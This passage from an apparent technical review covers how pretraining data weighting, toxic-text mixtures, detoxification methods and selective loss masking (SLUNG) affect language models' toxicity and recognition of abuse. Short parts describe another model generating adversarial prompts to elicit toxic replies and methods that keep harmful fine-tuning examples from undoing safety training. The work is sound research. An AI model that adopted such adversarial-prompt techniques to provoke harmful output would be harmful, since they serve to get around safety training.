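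The researchers also trained a linear probe on each of OLMo-1B's 384 attention heads to tell toxic Toxigen statements from harmless ones. Attention heads are components that each combine information from different positions in the text. Average probe accuracy was about 0.9 percentage points higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the one trained with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). The difference was more noticeable among the best heads, and the model trained with 4chan data had more heads with high accuracy.

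### The entanglement explanation

Li and colleagues think that extra toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal concept of toxicity. A network often represents a feature, such as toxicity, as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. If the network has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medical language, pushing the model away from toxicity would also damage its medical writing.

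They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

Each v is a direction of length 1, so an entanglement of 0 means that the feature shares nothing with any other, and 1 means that it coincides with another feature or its exact opposite. With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, not all features can have low entanglement. The largest value must be at least

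$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial sequences to test whether rare features are more entangled. Three random generators each produced four kinds of sequence, giving 12 features for a network with four dimensions. The formula gives a minimum entanglement of 0.43 for this setup. They then reduced the amount of data from one generator and trained ten networks at each level. When that generator's sequences were rare, their features were more entangled than the others. As the sequences became more common, their features' entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

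By analogy, a model trained on cleaned web text may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for something else. This is plausible, but Li and colleagues did not measure entanglement in OLMo-1B. They measured probe accuracy, which could improve because the model has learned more about toxicity, even if the overlap stays the same. They also listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction in each model and counted about 6 toxic ones without 4chan data and 11 with it. Many of the others were word fragments, so it's hard to see a clean concept of toxicity in either list.

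### The same models after post-training

If the explanation is right, models trained on 4chan should be easier to detoxify. Li and colleagues tried four detoxification methods. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful text. The second was steering, which shifts the output of attention heads away from the toxicity direction as the model generates text. They steered the 30 heads with the most accurate probes, at three strengths. The third, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on examples of good answers. The fourth, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains it on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

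The table compares the models trained with no 4chan data and with 10% 4chan data. "RTP" stands for Real Toxicity Prompts, and the loss is the average per token on ordinary web text. Lower is better for all three measures.

| Treatment | Toxigen, 0% | RTP, 0% | Loss, 0% | Toxigen, 10% | RTP, 10% | Loss, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
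| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

After every treatment, the model with 10% 4chan was less toxic than the clean model. However, the strong steering that produced the lowest toxicity also raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, so the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. The same strength raised the clean model's loss by only 0.28. Steering at a given strength evidently reduces toxicity more in the 4chan model, but also raises its loss more.

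It is fairer to compare models with similar losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model has a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. Of these two, the 4chan model is much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). The researchers trained their probes on Toxigen statements, which may help explain why steering works so much better there. On Real Toxicity Prompts, the 4chan model with weak steering matches the clean model with medium steering and has a lower loss (2.65 against 2.72). The 4chan model therefore has some advantage at equal loss, but it is smaller than it looks from the lowest figures in the table.

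SFT almost eliminated the difference between the models. Adding 10% 4chan lowered toxicity after SFT by about two points on each set of prompts and raised the loss by 0.03. The 4chan model was far more toxic before SFT, so SFT removed the extra toxicity but little more. For a developer who uses only SFT, adding 4chan would have made almost no difference on these measures.

With DPO, the benefit was large and the loss barely changed. Toxicity on Real Toxicity Prompts fell from 29.7 without 4chan to 19.9 with 5% and 13.0 with 10%. It was about the same at 15% and rose to 16.0 at 20%. Li and colleagues suggest that developers find the best amount for their own models by experiment. The DPO results matter more in practice than the steering results, because developers commonly use preference training and an outside user can't simply leave it out when running the model.

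### Missing controls and later tests

The experiment did not include a model trained on C4 and an equal amount of harmless forum posts. 4chan differs from most web pages in many ways besides toxicity. Its posts are short, informal and argumentative, and people reply to each other. A model trained on millions of them may be easier to steer or fine-tune because it has learned about conversation. The models with more 4chan also trained on more text in total, and the researchers equalized the number of tokens only for MMLU.

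Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, did control for the amount of text, though they measured refusal instead of toxicity. At the end of pretraining, they gave one copy of a model 500 million tokens of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. They gave another copy the same amount of ordinary web text. After SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the web-text copy but only 24 in the other. As with 4chan, a difference in pretraining that hardly showed after SFT mattered under DPO. The critiques may have caused this, though, so the result is not evidence that raw abuse would have helped.

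In the main rebuttal, O'Brien and colleagues argue that the case for adding toxic text applies only to tendencies such as rudeness. They also retested models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025), which were trained on data filtered for harmful text using the higher of two classifiers' safety scores. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. This result agrees with Li and colleagues' view that deletion is a weak defence against bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that adding toxic text is a better one.

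None of this work repeats the 4chan experiment on a large model. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues described the open studies of filtering for safety as limited to models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their own models have 6.9 billion, but they filtered text about biology, not abusive text. If toxic text helps because of superposition, the benefit might shrink in larger models, which have more dimensions. But larger models also learn more features, so the benefit could equally stay the same.

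### Reading the doses as weights

Longpre and colleagues' results at different thresholds don't show what intermediate weights would do. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 still removes the most toxic documents and also removes milder ones, whereas an intermediate weight would keep some influence from all of them. A model that learns a little from threats could represent abuse very differently from a model whose only abusive training text is mildly rude.

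The results at different thresholds suggest how much downweighting could gain over deletion. Deleting every C4 document that scored above 0.5 lowered recognition by 1.8%. If keeping those documents at a low weight fully restored recognition, the gain would be 1.8%, and the model would probably write more toxic text than after deletion. Downweighting could gain more at a threshold of 0.3, particularly on posts meant to fool a classifier. The case for an intermediate weight is weak for a developer who deletes only the most toxic documents and plans to fine-tune a moderation classifier anyway.

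Li and colleagues' mixtures are closer to a test of sampling weights, because the amount of 4chan varies while the other text stays the same. In a corpus that is 20% 4chan, giving the 4chan text a sampling weight of 0.44 reduces its share to 10%. After DPO, Toxigen toxicity was 29.3 for the model trained with 20% 4chan, 27.5 for the one with 10% and 38.9 for the one with none. For such a corpus, an intermediate weight would therefore give lower Toxigen toxicity after DPO than deleting the 4chan text or keeping it at full weight.

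Few developers have a corpus like that. Mendu and colleagues' classifier labelled about 4% of Common Crawl pages toxic, and many of those pages are milder than 4chan. At such low shares, Li and colleagues' results suggest that increasing the amount of toxic text helps if the model is later trained with DPO. Their DPO model with 5% 4chan had a toxicity of 33.9 on Toxigen. A sampling weight of 0.2 would cut the share to about 1%, which would probably move the toxicity back towards 38.9. If their finding holds for ordinary corpora, a developer who uses DPO should keep toxic text at full weight. A developer who releases the base model without further training should reduce or delete it, because each addition of 4chan up to 20% made the base model's output worse.

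Even the 0% condition included some toxic text. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.6% of C4 documents have a toxicity score of at least 0.5, even after the word-list filter. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a model has seen no toxic text.

The mixtures also don't show what a loss weight would do, because a loss weight would keep every 4chan post in training instead of leaving some out.

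## Experiments with lower weights

Korbak and colleagues tested low weights directly, comparing ordinary pretraining with deletion, two kinds of reweighting, a penalty on unwanted text, and control tags. All their models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

The comparison covered three tasks: avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's official style guide. Each task assigns a reward R to every sentence or line of code. For toxicity, R is the negative of the toxicity probability given by Detoxify, so it ranges from −1 for an unmistakable insult to 0 for a harmless sentence.

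### The training objectives

A ten-sentence forum post might contain one threat that scores 0.9 for toxicity and nine sentences that score close to 0. Filtering averages these scores to about 0.09 and deletes the whole post if that average is above the cutoff. The toxicity experiment used a very strict cutoff of about 0.0008. Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier to filter longer chunks of text and removed only those scoring above 0.25.

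Reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics, multiplies each sentence's loss by

$$w_i = \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i}{\beta}\right)$$

where the constant β controls how steeply the weight falls as toxicity rises. With β = 1, the threat gets a weight of e^(−0.9), or 0.41, and the other nine sentences stay near 1. This is soft downweighting in its plainest form.

Advantage-weighted regression compares the reward with a prediction of it:

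$$w_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{R_i - V_{ij}}{\beta}\right)$$

At each token j, an extra output of the model predicts the sentence's reward, V. If the post has been friendly so far, V is near 0 and the threat's weight is again about 0.41, but if the post has been abusive throughout, V might be −0.8 and the weight rises to 0.90. Any weight that depends only on the preceding text cancels in a perfectly fitted model. When this is true of V, both kinds of reweighting have the same target distribution, which may be why their results were similar.

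Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss for acceptable sentences. For each token of an unacceptable sentence, it replaces −log p with

$$-\alpha \log(1 - p)$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large when the model gives the token a high probability, so training pushes that probability down. It applies to every token in the threat, including "the" and "you".

Conditional training keeps every sentence at full weight and puts a control tag in front of it, one for acceptable sentences and another for the rest. To generate text, the developer starts the model with the acceptable tag and prevents it from writing further tags. A perfectly fitted model would then write as if it had trained only on acceptable sentences, but its parameters would still hold what it learned from the others. The model is also trained to predict the tags, and therefore to predict whether the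 next sentence will be acceptable.

### Toxicity and general ability

To measure toxicity, the researchers drew 4,096 unprompted texts from each model and scored them with Detoxify. The average score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained conditionally, a reduction by a factor of almost 13. Filtering came first or second on every task, although for personal information and Python code it reduced general ability more than any other method. The researchers measured general ability partly by how closely a model's probabilities matched those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

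The two reweighting methods did poorly. They reduced unwanted text only slightly and lost a lot of general ability.

The methods also differed in how well they resisted prompts meant to elicit toxic replies. Another language model wrote these prompts over ten rounds, building on the most successful ones from earlier rounds. The best prompt it found for each model led to replies with an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for conditional training, and 0.008 for unlikelihood training. But unlikelihood training made the model much worse at predicting the last word of a passage, probably because its strict cutoff penalized a lot of ordinary vocabulary in nearly harmless sentences.

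Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the tags late, after ordinary pretraining on the first half or the first 90% of the data. At this scale, adding tags late worked less well than using them from the start. Toxicity stayed higher, and the score for personal information was 0.0018 with tags in the second half only, compared with 0.0013 with tags throughout.

### How mild the weights were

The poor results for reweighting are much weaker evidence against soft downweighting than they seem, because of the settings listed in the paper's appendix. The table also includes scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers fine-tuned each model.

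| Method | Unit | Treatment of toxic text | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | GLUE, personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | | Weight 1 | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | Sentence | Weight 1, with a tag | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | Document | Weight 0 | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | Sentence | Penalty | 64 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | Token | Weight depends on prediction | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
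| Reward-weighted | Sentence | Weight 0.37 to 1 | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |

With β = 1, no sentence can get a weight below e^(−1), or 0.37, so even the most toxic sentence counts more than a third as much as a harmless one. At best, these weights would lower the average toxicity of a perfectly fitted model from 0.0141 to about 0.005, which is still almost five times the figure for conditional training. Matching conditional training would require a weight of about 0.08 for the most toxic sentences, and therefore a β of about 0.39.

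On the other two tasks, reward-weighted regression barely changed the weights, because it used β = 10 and the rewards are counts per character. A 100-character sentence containing two names has a reward of −0.02 and therefore a weight of e^(−0.002), or 0.998. This is nearly the same as ordinary pretraining, so it is unsurprising that it leaked about as much personal information.

The loss of ability on the toxicity task probably has more to do with the batch size. Both reweighting methods used batches of 1,024 sequences, while all the others used 64, so the reweighted models had a sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. If every sequence filled GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens, they had about 3,200 updates and the others about 51,000. Reward-weighted regression also kept the same learning rate as ordinary training. Its GLUE score of 58.2 is not far above the 53.4 of a network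 with no pretraining, which suggests that the model had barely been trained. Advantage-weighted regression used the same large batch but twice the learning rate, and scored 66.0.

The weights can hardly explain such a drop, because most sentences in the Pile are harmless and kept a weight near 1. In the personal-information runs, where every method used a batch of 64, reward-weighted regression scored 70.1, two points below ordinary training and within the variation between fine-tuning runs. β also differed between the tasks, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, but undertraining is the simplest explanation.

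The original comparison has some merit. The researchers tuned each method's batch size on its training loss, and chose β from the settings they considered by looking at toxicity and general ability. Sharper weights may have done worse on those measures. But comparing tuned methods doesn't isolate the effect of a weight, particularly when one method gets a sixteenth as many updates.

Filtering and reweighting also affected different text. A sentence with a toxicity of 0.001 kept 99.9% of its weight under reweighting, whereas filtering removed a document averaging 0.001. Filtering therefore reduced both mild text and threats far more than reweighting did. However, sentence weights, like token weights, should work better than document weights against provocation.

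The experiment therefore shows that a mild sentence weight is a weak way to reduce toxic generation, but not what a weight of 0.1 would do in a model with a normal number of updates. Korbak and colleagues also didn't test whether any of the models could recognize toxicity, although that ability is the main reason to prefer a low weight to deletion. The closest GLUE task, judging whether a film review is positive, is very different from spotting a veiled threat. On that task, the ordinary model scored 89.0, conditional training 88.5 and filtering 87.2.

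### Sampling by quality rating

There is more evidence on graded weights for text quality, where researchers have compared them with hard cuts directly. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two texts was better written, had more facts, had more educational value or required more expertise. From 250,000 such comparisons for each criterion they trained a model to give every document a rating s. They then drew documents without replacement, with probabilities

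$$p(d_i) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right)$$

The temperature τ sets how much the ratings matter. The method takes only the top-rated documents when τ is 0 and ignores the ratings when τ is infinite. The researchers point out that the method is the sampling version of reward-weighted regression. It therefore uses the same formula that did so poorly for toxicity.

They rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and mostly used τ = 2. At that setting, a document two standard deviations below average has 0.37 times the weight of an average one, which is also the lowest weight in the toxicity experiment. They selected 30 billion of 260 billion tokens with each method and trained models with 1.3 billion parameters. Random selection gave a perplexity of 8.96 on held-out text and an average score of 44.9 on ten tasks.

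| Criterion | Perplexity, top-rated only | Perplexity, τ = 2 | Task score, top-rated only | Task score, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 10.53 | 8.90 | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| Facts | 10.56 | 8.91 | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Educational value | 10.59 | 8.91 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Required expertise | 11.54 | 8.93 | 43.9 | 46.0 |

Graded sampling always gave a much lower perplexity than the hard cut. Its average task scores were at least as good, with a tie under the best criterion. Under that criterion, the hard cut gained more in reading comprehension but fell below random selection in commonsense reasoning and world knowledge. Graded sampling by educational value improved on random selection in all ten tasks, and did about as well as random selection did with 50% more data.

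The low-rated documents evidently contain something useful. When Wettig and colleagues selected text with few facts or little need for expertise, the models got better at all three commonsense tasks.

The softer method also did less to exclude particular groups. The researchers applied their ratings to web pages in which people and businesses describe themselves, keeping a tenth of the pages. Sampling for required expertise kept 6% of pages by people who called themselves "mommy" and 22% of those by postdoctoral fellows. Taking the top-rated pages made these differences much larger.

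### Resampling towards a target

Another approach is to decide what the training text should look like and weight documents by how well they fit. Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, call their version DSIR. They count words and pairs of words in a target collection, such as Wikipedia and books, and in the raw corpus. A document with word counts z gets the weight

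$$w(z) = \frac{\hat p_{\text{target}}(z)}{\hat p_{\text{raw}}(z)}$$

and the program draws documents without replacement in proportion to their weights. This is the importance weight of survey and simulation theory, with the numerator and denominator both estimated from word counts.

They selected 51.2 million short passages from the 1.6 billion in the Pile and trained a BERT-style model on each selection. DSIR scored 82.3 on GLUE, against 81.4 for taking the passages with the highest weights and 80.3 for random selection. The 0.9-point advantage over taking the highest weights is uncertain, because each method scored higher on four tasks and most of the difference came from two tasks whose scores varied a good deal between fine-tuning runs.

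Softness was a drawback in another part of the same experiment. The makers of GPT-3 had filtered web pages by comparing a classifier's score s with a random cutoff, so that low-scoring pages occasionally got through. With the distribution they used, the chance of keeping a page is

$$(2 - s)^{-9}$$

or 42% for a score of 0.9, 2.6% for 0.5 and 0.2% for 0. That is a graded sampling weight in a famous model. But when Xie and colleagues used it on the Pile, it scored 79.9, worse than random selection, while taking the top-scoring passages scored 81.5. They suspect that the random cutoff let in too much variety.

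For narrow subjects, DSIR and a hard cut on classifier scores performed about equally well. When the researchers continued training an existing model on text chosen for a particular task, such as classifying biomedical abstracts, DSIR averaged 83.8 and the hard cut 83.7. They suggest that variety in the text may matter less when the model is trained for a single task.

DSIR's weights can also differ so much that sampling in proportion to them is close to keeping only the highest-weighted passages. A passage of 128 words has 255 words and word pairs. If one passage fits the target better than another by only 0.05 in log probability for each word and pair, its weight is about 340,000 times as large (e^12.75). *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) finds that the original method is biased by document length because the log weight is a sum, and tests a version that uses the average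 instead. The original experiments avoided most of this bias by cutting the text into passages of equal length.

A good weighting scheme can't make up for a poor target. In Wettig and colleagues' comparison, DSIR scored lower than random selection with either Wikipedia (42.9) or books (43.8) as the target.

### Weights based on the loss

Some recent methods need no quality score, because they set each text's weight from the model's own loss during training. Sow, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Loss-Based Sample Reweighting for Improved Large Language Model Pretraining*, rescale the losses in each batch to a number h between −1 and 1 and compute

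$$s_i = \min(h_i + 1,\; 1), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{s_i/r}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/r}}$$

Text with a low loss gets a low weight, since the model already predicts it well. All text in the upper half of the loss range gets the same weight, so that one garbled page can't dominate the batch. The parameter r starts large, which makes the weights nearly equal, and gradually decreases during training. At r = 1, the easiest text counts 0.37 times as much as the hardest.

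Compared with equal weights, the method raised the average score on 19 tasks from 46.6 to 47.6 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 49.8 to 51.1 for one with 7 billion. Scores improved on 11 tasks for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and on 14 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Gains were less consistent in the smallest models, where predictions of computer code got slightly worse.

Sow and colleagues prove that downweighting low-loss examples tightens a bound on how fast training converges, provided no weight is more than twice the average. The proof assumes that one setting of the parameters can minimize the loss on every example. This cannot hold for web text, where the same passage can continue in many ways, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the proof is.

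The extreme version of their rule gives double weight to the half of the examples with the highest losses and drops the rest. They say it "performs poorly in practice". However, *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses hard cuts successfully. This method first drops the easiest sequences in a batch, then trains the model to predict only the tokens with the highest loss or the greatest uncertainty. On models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched or improved perplexity with less computation. One difference from the extreme rule is that the model still sees the excluded tokens in the remaining sequences as context.

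Two other methods outperformed hard selection. *Self-Influence Guided Data Reweighting for Language Model Pre-training* (2023) weights texts by how strongly training on a text affects the model's prediction of that text, which may indicate noise. This weighting outperformed both random selection and filtering by the same score on five datasets. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training*, a 2026 conference paper, raises the loss weight of texts that resemble a set of good examples. It reports better general performance than selecting or mixing the data beforehand with the same computation.

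Whether harder text should get more weight is less settled than these successes suggest. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li and colleagues give each domain a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its loss, then rescale the weights to average 1, as with stabilized weights. A domain with a quarter of another's loss therefore gets twice the weight. This favours easier domains, whereas Sow and colleagues favour harder text within each batch. In a test on 30 billion tokens, the weights for mathematics settled at two to three times those for general knowledge, and the rule did about as well as the best ratio the researchers had found by hand. Both rules may be right, one across domains and the other within batches, but neither supports a general principle that harder text should get more weight.

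### From low quality to harm

For low-quality text, the evidence mostly favours graded weights over a severe hard cut, mainly because a severe cut loses variety. The hard cut in *QuRating* discarded 88% of the corpus, and the one in DSIR discarded 97%. This reason applies much less to toxic text. A developer who deletes the most toxic 5% keeps nearly all the variety, so graded weights would have far less to preserve.

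The model trained with graded sampling had lower perplexity on held-out web text because it had seen some of everything, including documents with low ratings. A model trained with a graded weight on toxic text should also predict toxic text better than one that never saw any. That may help it recognize abuse, but it also makes it better at writing abuse. In the quality experiments, the goal was better prediction across the whole web, so the researchers didn't have to separate the ability to recognize a kind of text from the ability to write it.

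A developer also can't simply reuse the quality scores, since filtering by quality increased toxic generation in Longpre and colleagues' experiment. Loss-based weights would be just as unreliable. Sow and colleagues' rule would reduce the weight of a stock insult and keep a rare coded slur at a high weight, which might happen to help a developer who wants the model to recognize such language. But the rule would also give a high weight to a difficult paper on flu transmission, because it doesn't account for what the text could be used for.

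The protection against a classifier's mistakes does carry over, since graded sampling also kept more of the pages whose quality ratings were too low.

The case for downweighting hazardous knowledge, rather than removing it, is weak. If a few missed documents are enough to undermine a filter, as *DETER* warns, then 10,000 documents at a weight of 0.1 are far too many. *DETER* periodically trains the model to predict the unwanted text worse, whereas a low weight would still train it to predict that text better.

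### Fractional weights on harmful examples

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pretrained models with several weights between 0 and 1 on the same harmful text. Li and colleagues came closest with their 4chan mixtures, but they added abusive text instead of reducing the weight of text already in the data.

Some fine-tuning methods give harmful text fractional weights to keep a customer's training examples from undoing a finished model's safety training. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) learns a weight for each example by comparing the data with safe and harmful reference sets. In a test with 500 harmful examples, their average weight was 0.77, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 when the method used only one of the reference sets. If safe examples have a weight of about 1, the 500 harmful ones still count as much as 385 safe ones. Because their remaining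 influence could build up over many updates, the method trains only on the examples with the highest weights.

*Antibody* (2026) relies more on the weights. It gives a low weight to examples where the model assigns a higher probability to a refusal than to the answer in the training data, as a safety-trained model should when the request is harmful. Harmless examples therefore dominate each update. In its experiments, the model's loss fell on the harmless examples and stayed high on the harmful ones, whereas with ordinary fine-tuning it fell on both.

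Weights of this kind can fail because they depend on the model being trained. If a little harmful text gets through and makes refusals less probable, the next harmful example gets a higher weight and does more damage. *Antibody* tries to prevent this by adding an objective to the earlier safety training that is meant to keep the weights on harmful examples low. Scores from a separate classifier, such as those in Korbak and colleagues' experiment, don't have this problem because they stay the same as the model changes.

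## Keeping text in context without training the model to produce it

A document weight reduces everything the model learns from a document by the same factor. If the news report that quotes a threat gets a weight of 0.1, the model learns less about writing threats, but it also learns less from predicting the judge's reaction. A developer who wants to reduce only what the model learns about writing threats has to treat the quoted threat differently from the rest of the report.

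Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, point out that every token has two roles in training. It is a target, which the model learns to predict, and then it is context for predicting later tokens. They write the loss with separate sequences for targets, y, and context, c:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i})$$

Ordinary training uses each token both as a target to predict and as context for predicting later tokens. A token's loss weight multiplies only the penalty for predicting that token, so even a weight of 0 leaves it available as context.

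### SLUNG on one sentence

Wang and colleagues call their method Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate, or SLUNG. A classifier divides the text into high-risk and low-risk tokens, and the training program uses a different loss for each. For example, in the sentence "You pretentious idiot, he wrote, so the moderators banned him", the classifier might mark "pretentious idiot" as high-risk.

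| Token to predict | Preceding text | Masked SLUNG | Unlikelihood SLUNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| pretentious | You | No loss | Penalty if the model expects it |
| idiot | You pretentious | No loss | Penalty if the model expects it |
| he | You pretentious idiot, | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| banned | You pretentious idiot, he wrote, so the moderators | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |

At each position the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. Later positions can also use earlier hidden states through attention. In ordinary training, the hidden state at "pretentious" is trained to predict "idiot". Masking removes the loss on "idiot", so the only gradients that reach this hidden state come from later, harmless words.

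The loss on "banned" supplies such a gradient. To predict "banned" rather than "thanked", the model needs to represent the quoted words as an insult. The gradient flows back through attention to the hidden states at "pretentious" and "idiot", and changes the parameters that produced them so that those states carry more useful information.

This works only if the harmless text depends on the harmful text. If the sentence had continued "he wrote on Tuesday", the model would have learned little about the insult. A thread containing only insults would teach the model almost nothing.

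With l_i = 1 for high-risk tokens and 0 for the others, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \Bigl[(1-l_i)\,\log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) + l_i\, f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Bigr]$$

Masked SLUNG sets f to 0. Unlikelihood SLUNG sets f to log(1 − p), which gives the kind of penalty Korbak and colleagues tested. The penalty, −log(1 − p), is 2.3 when p is 0.9 but only 0.01 when p is 0.01.

In the ideal case, masking should reduce provoked toxicity far more than a document weight can. Suppose that in abusive threads, 60% of the sentences after an abusive post are also abusive. A perfectly fitted model trained on those threads with a document weight of 0.1 would still continue with abuse 60% of the time when the context clearly came from such a thread. If the developer masked the abusive sentences, only the harmless ones would contribute to the loss, and the model would always write a harmless sentence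 next. But if the prompt stops in the middle of an insult that never occurs in harmless text, the loss doesn't determine what comes next, just as with deletion.

### The Reddit experiment

Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on a nearly finished version of OLMo 1B. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of its training, about 4 billion tokens, replacing some documents with Reddit text. The Reddit documents contained 212 million tokens, and all had failed the toxicity filter used for OLMo's training corpus, Dolma. Because of that filter, the model had seen little toxic text before.

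A classifier scored each Reddit sentence from 0 to 1. The researchers called sentences below 0.0001 not toxic, those above 0.99 definitely toxic, and the rest possibly toxic. They compared five models:

| Model | Not toxic (97M tokens) | Possibly toxic (81M) | Definitely toxic (34M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (original OLMo) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Low-risk | Ordinary loss | Absent | Absent |
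| Toxic | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Masked SLUNG | Ordinary loss | No loss | No loss |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | Penalty |

The researchers ran each method three times, with different data orders and different selections of Reddit text. To measure recognition, they trained linear probes on the model's last layer with 8,000 texts from CivilComments, a set of labelled online comments, and computed the AUROC on another 2,000. To measure toxic generation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts from Real Toxicity Prompts and scored the continuations with the Perspective API.

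The control model generated the least toxic text but was the worst at recognizing toxic text. The toxic model generated significantly more toxic text than any other model. Both SLUNG models recognized toxic comments better than the toxic model did, while generating much less toxic text.

The low-risk model was no better at recognition than the control, so exposure to Reddit's informal style doesn't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues' 4chan experiment had left that possibility open. The low-risk model also serves as a direct test of deletion, since it trained on the same kind of documents with the toxic sentences removed. Removing those sentences did not produce the gain in recognition that came from masking them.

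Surprisingly, the SLUNG models outperformed the model trained on all the toxic text at full weight. One possible reason is that their hidden states did not have to predict toxic text. Another is that SLUNG gives the model information that ordinary training does not, because the classifier's labels determine which loss each token gets. The unlikelihood model can reduce its penalty by learning which sentences the classifier would flag, which is close to what the probe tests. A model trained with control tags would have been a fairer comparison than the full-weight model because it would have received the same labels.

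After instruction tuning on 150,000 examples, recognition improved in all the models, and the two SLUNG models still had the best combinations of recognition and low toxicity.

Wang and colleagues also varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in shorter runs of a billion tokens. More toxic text improved recognition under both ordinary training and masking. Toxic generation also rose under both, but much less under masking. Unlikelihood training worked well with small amounts of toxic text but benefited less from larger amounts. The researchers trained only one model at each setting, so small differences may be due to chance.

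#### The cost of the penalty

None of the methods made the model worse at predicting ordinary Dolma text, where perplexity was 10.82 or 10.83 for every retrained model. On non-toxic Reddit text, perplexity was 18.78 for the control, 17.19 for the low-risk model, 17.14 with masking and 17.91 with the unlikelihood penalty. The penalty therefore removed almost half of the improvement the model could have gained from the harmless Reddit sentences.

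The researchers had already limited this damage by penalizing only the definitely toxic sentences. When they also penalized the possibly toxic ones, performance fell slightly, which they attribute to false alarms. False alarms do less harm with masking, because the model isn't trained to produce a harmless sentence flagged by mistake but still uses it to predict the sentences that follow.

#### What the experiment leaves open

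The experiment changed only the last training steps of one small model. Masking from the beginning might work better, because the model would have longer to learn from the context. It might also work worse, because early in training the model may not yet be able to connect an insult with its consequences several sentences later.

Wang and colleagues tested recognition only with a probe, not by asking the model to moderate a comment or refuse a request. Their generation test used only the model's most probable continuation of each prompt, so it would miss toxic replies that appear once in 25 attempts. They leave resistance to adversarial prompts for future work, and they did not test how easily fine-tuning could turn a model that recognizes abuse well into one that writes it.

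### Learning facts without names

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how much a model can learn from text around the masked tokens. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors, masking or penalizing the authors' names, and then asked it questions about them. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
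| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model usually wrote "he" or "she" instead, although nothing in its training explicitly penalized names. This may be because raising the probability of "she" during training lowers the probability of every other word at that position, and names are never targets that would raise their probability again.

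Masking reduced the model's fully correct answers by about a quarter, but the model still learned many facts about people it almost never named. Developers want a model to learn from toxic text without producing it, but the same separation is a risk with hazardous text. A model trained on a laboratory protocol with only the pathogen's name masked could still learn the procedure, and a user can supply the name.

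### Masking low-quality text

Yuan and colleagues' experiments suggest that masking is a poor way to handle text that is simply wrong. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with wrong words that were plausible according to a small language model. For example, "lead" was the replacement word in "My Tasks will lead you to the tasks". They then measured how much these errors raised a model's loss on clean text.

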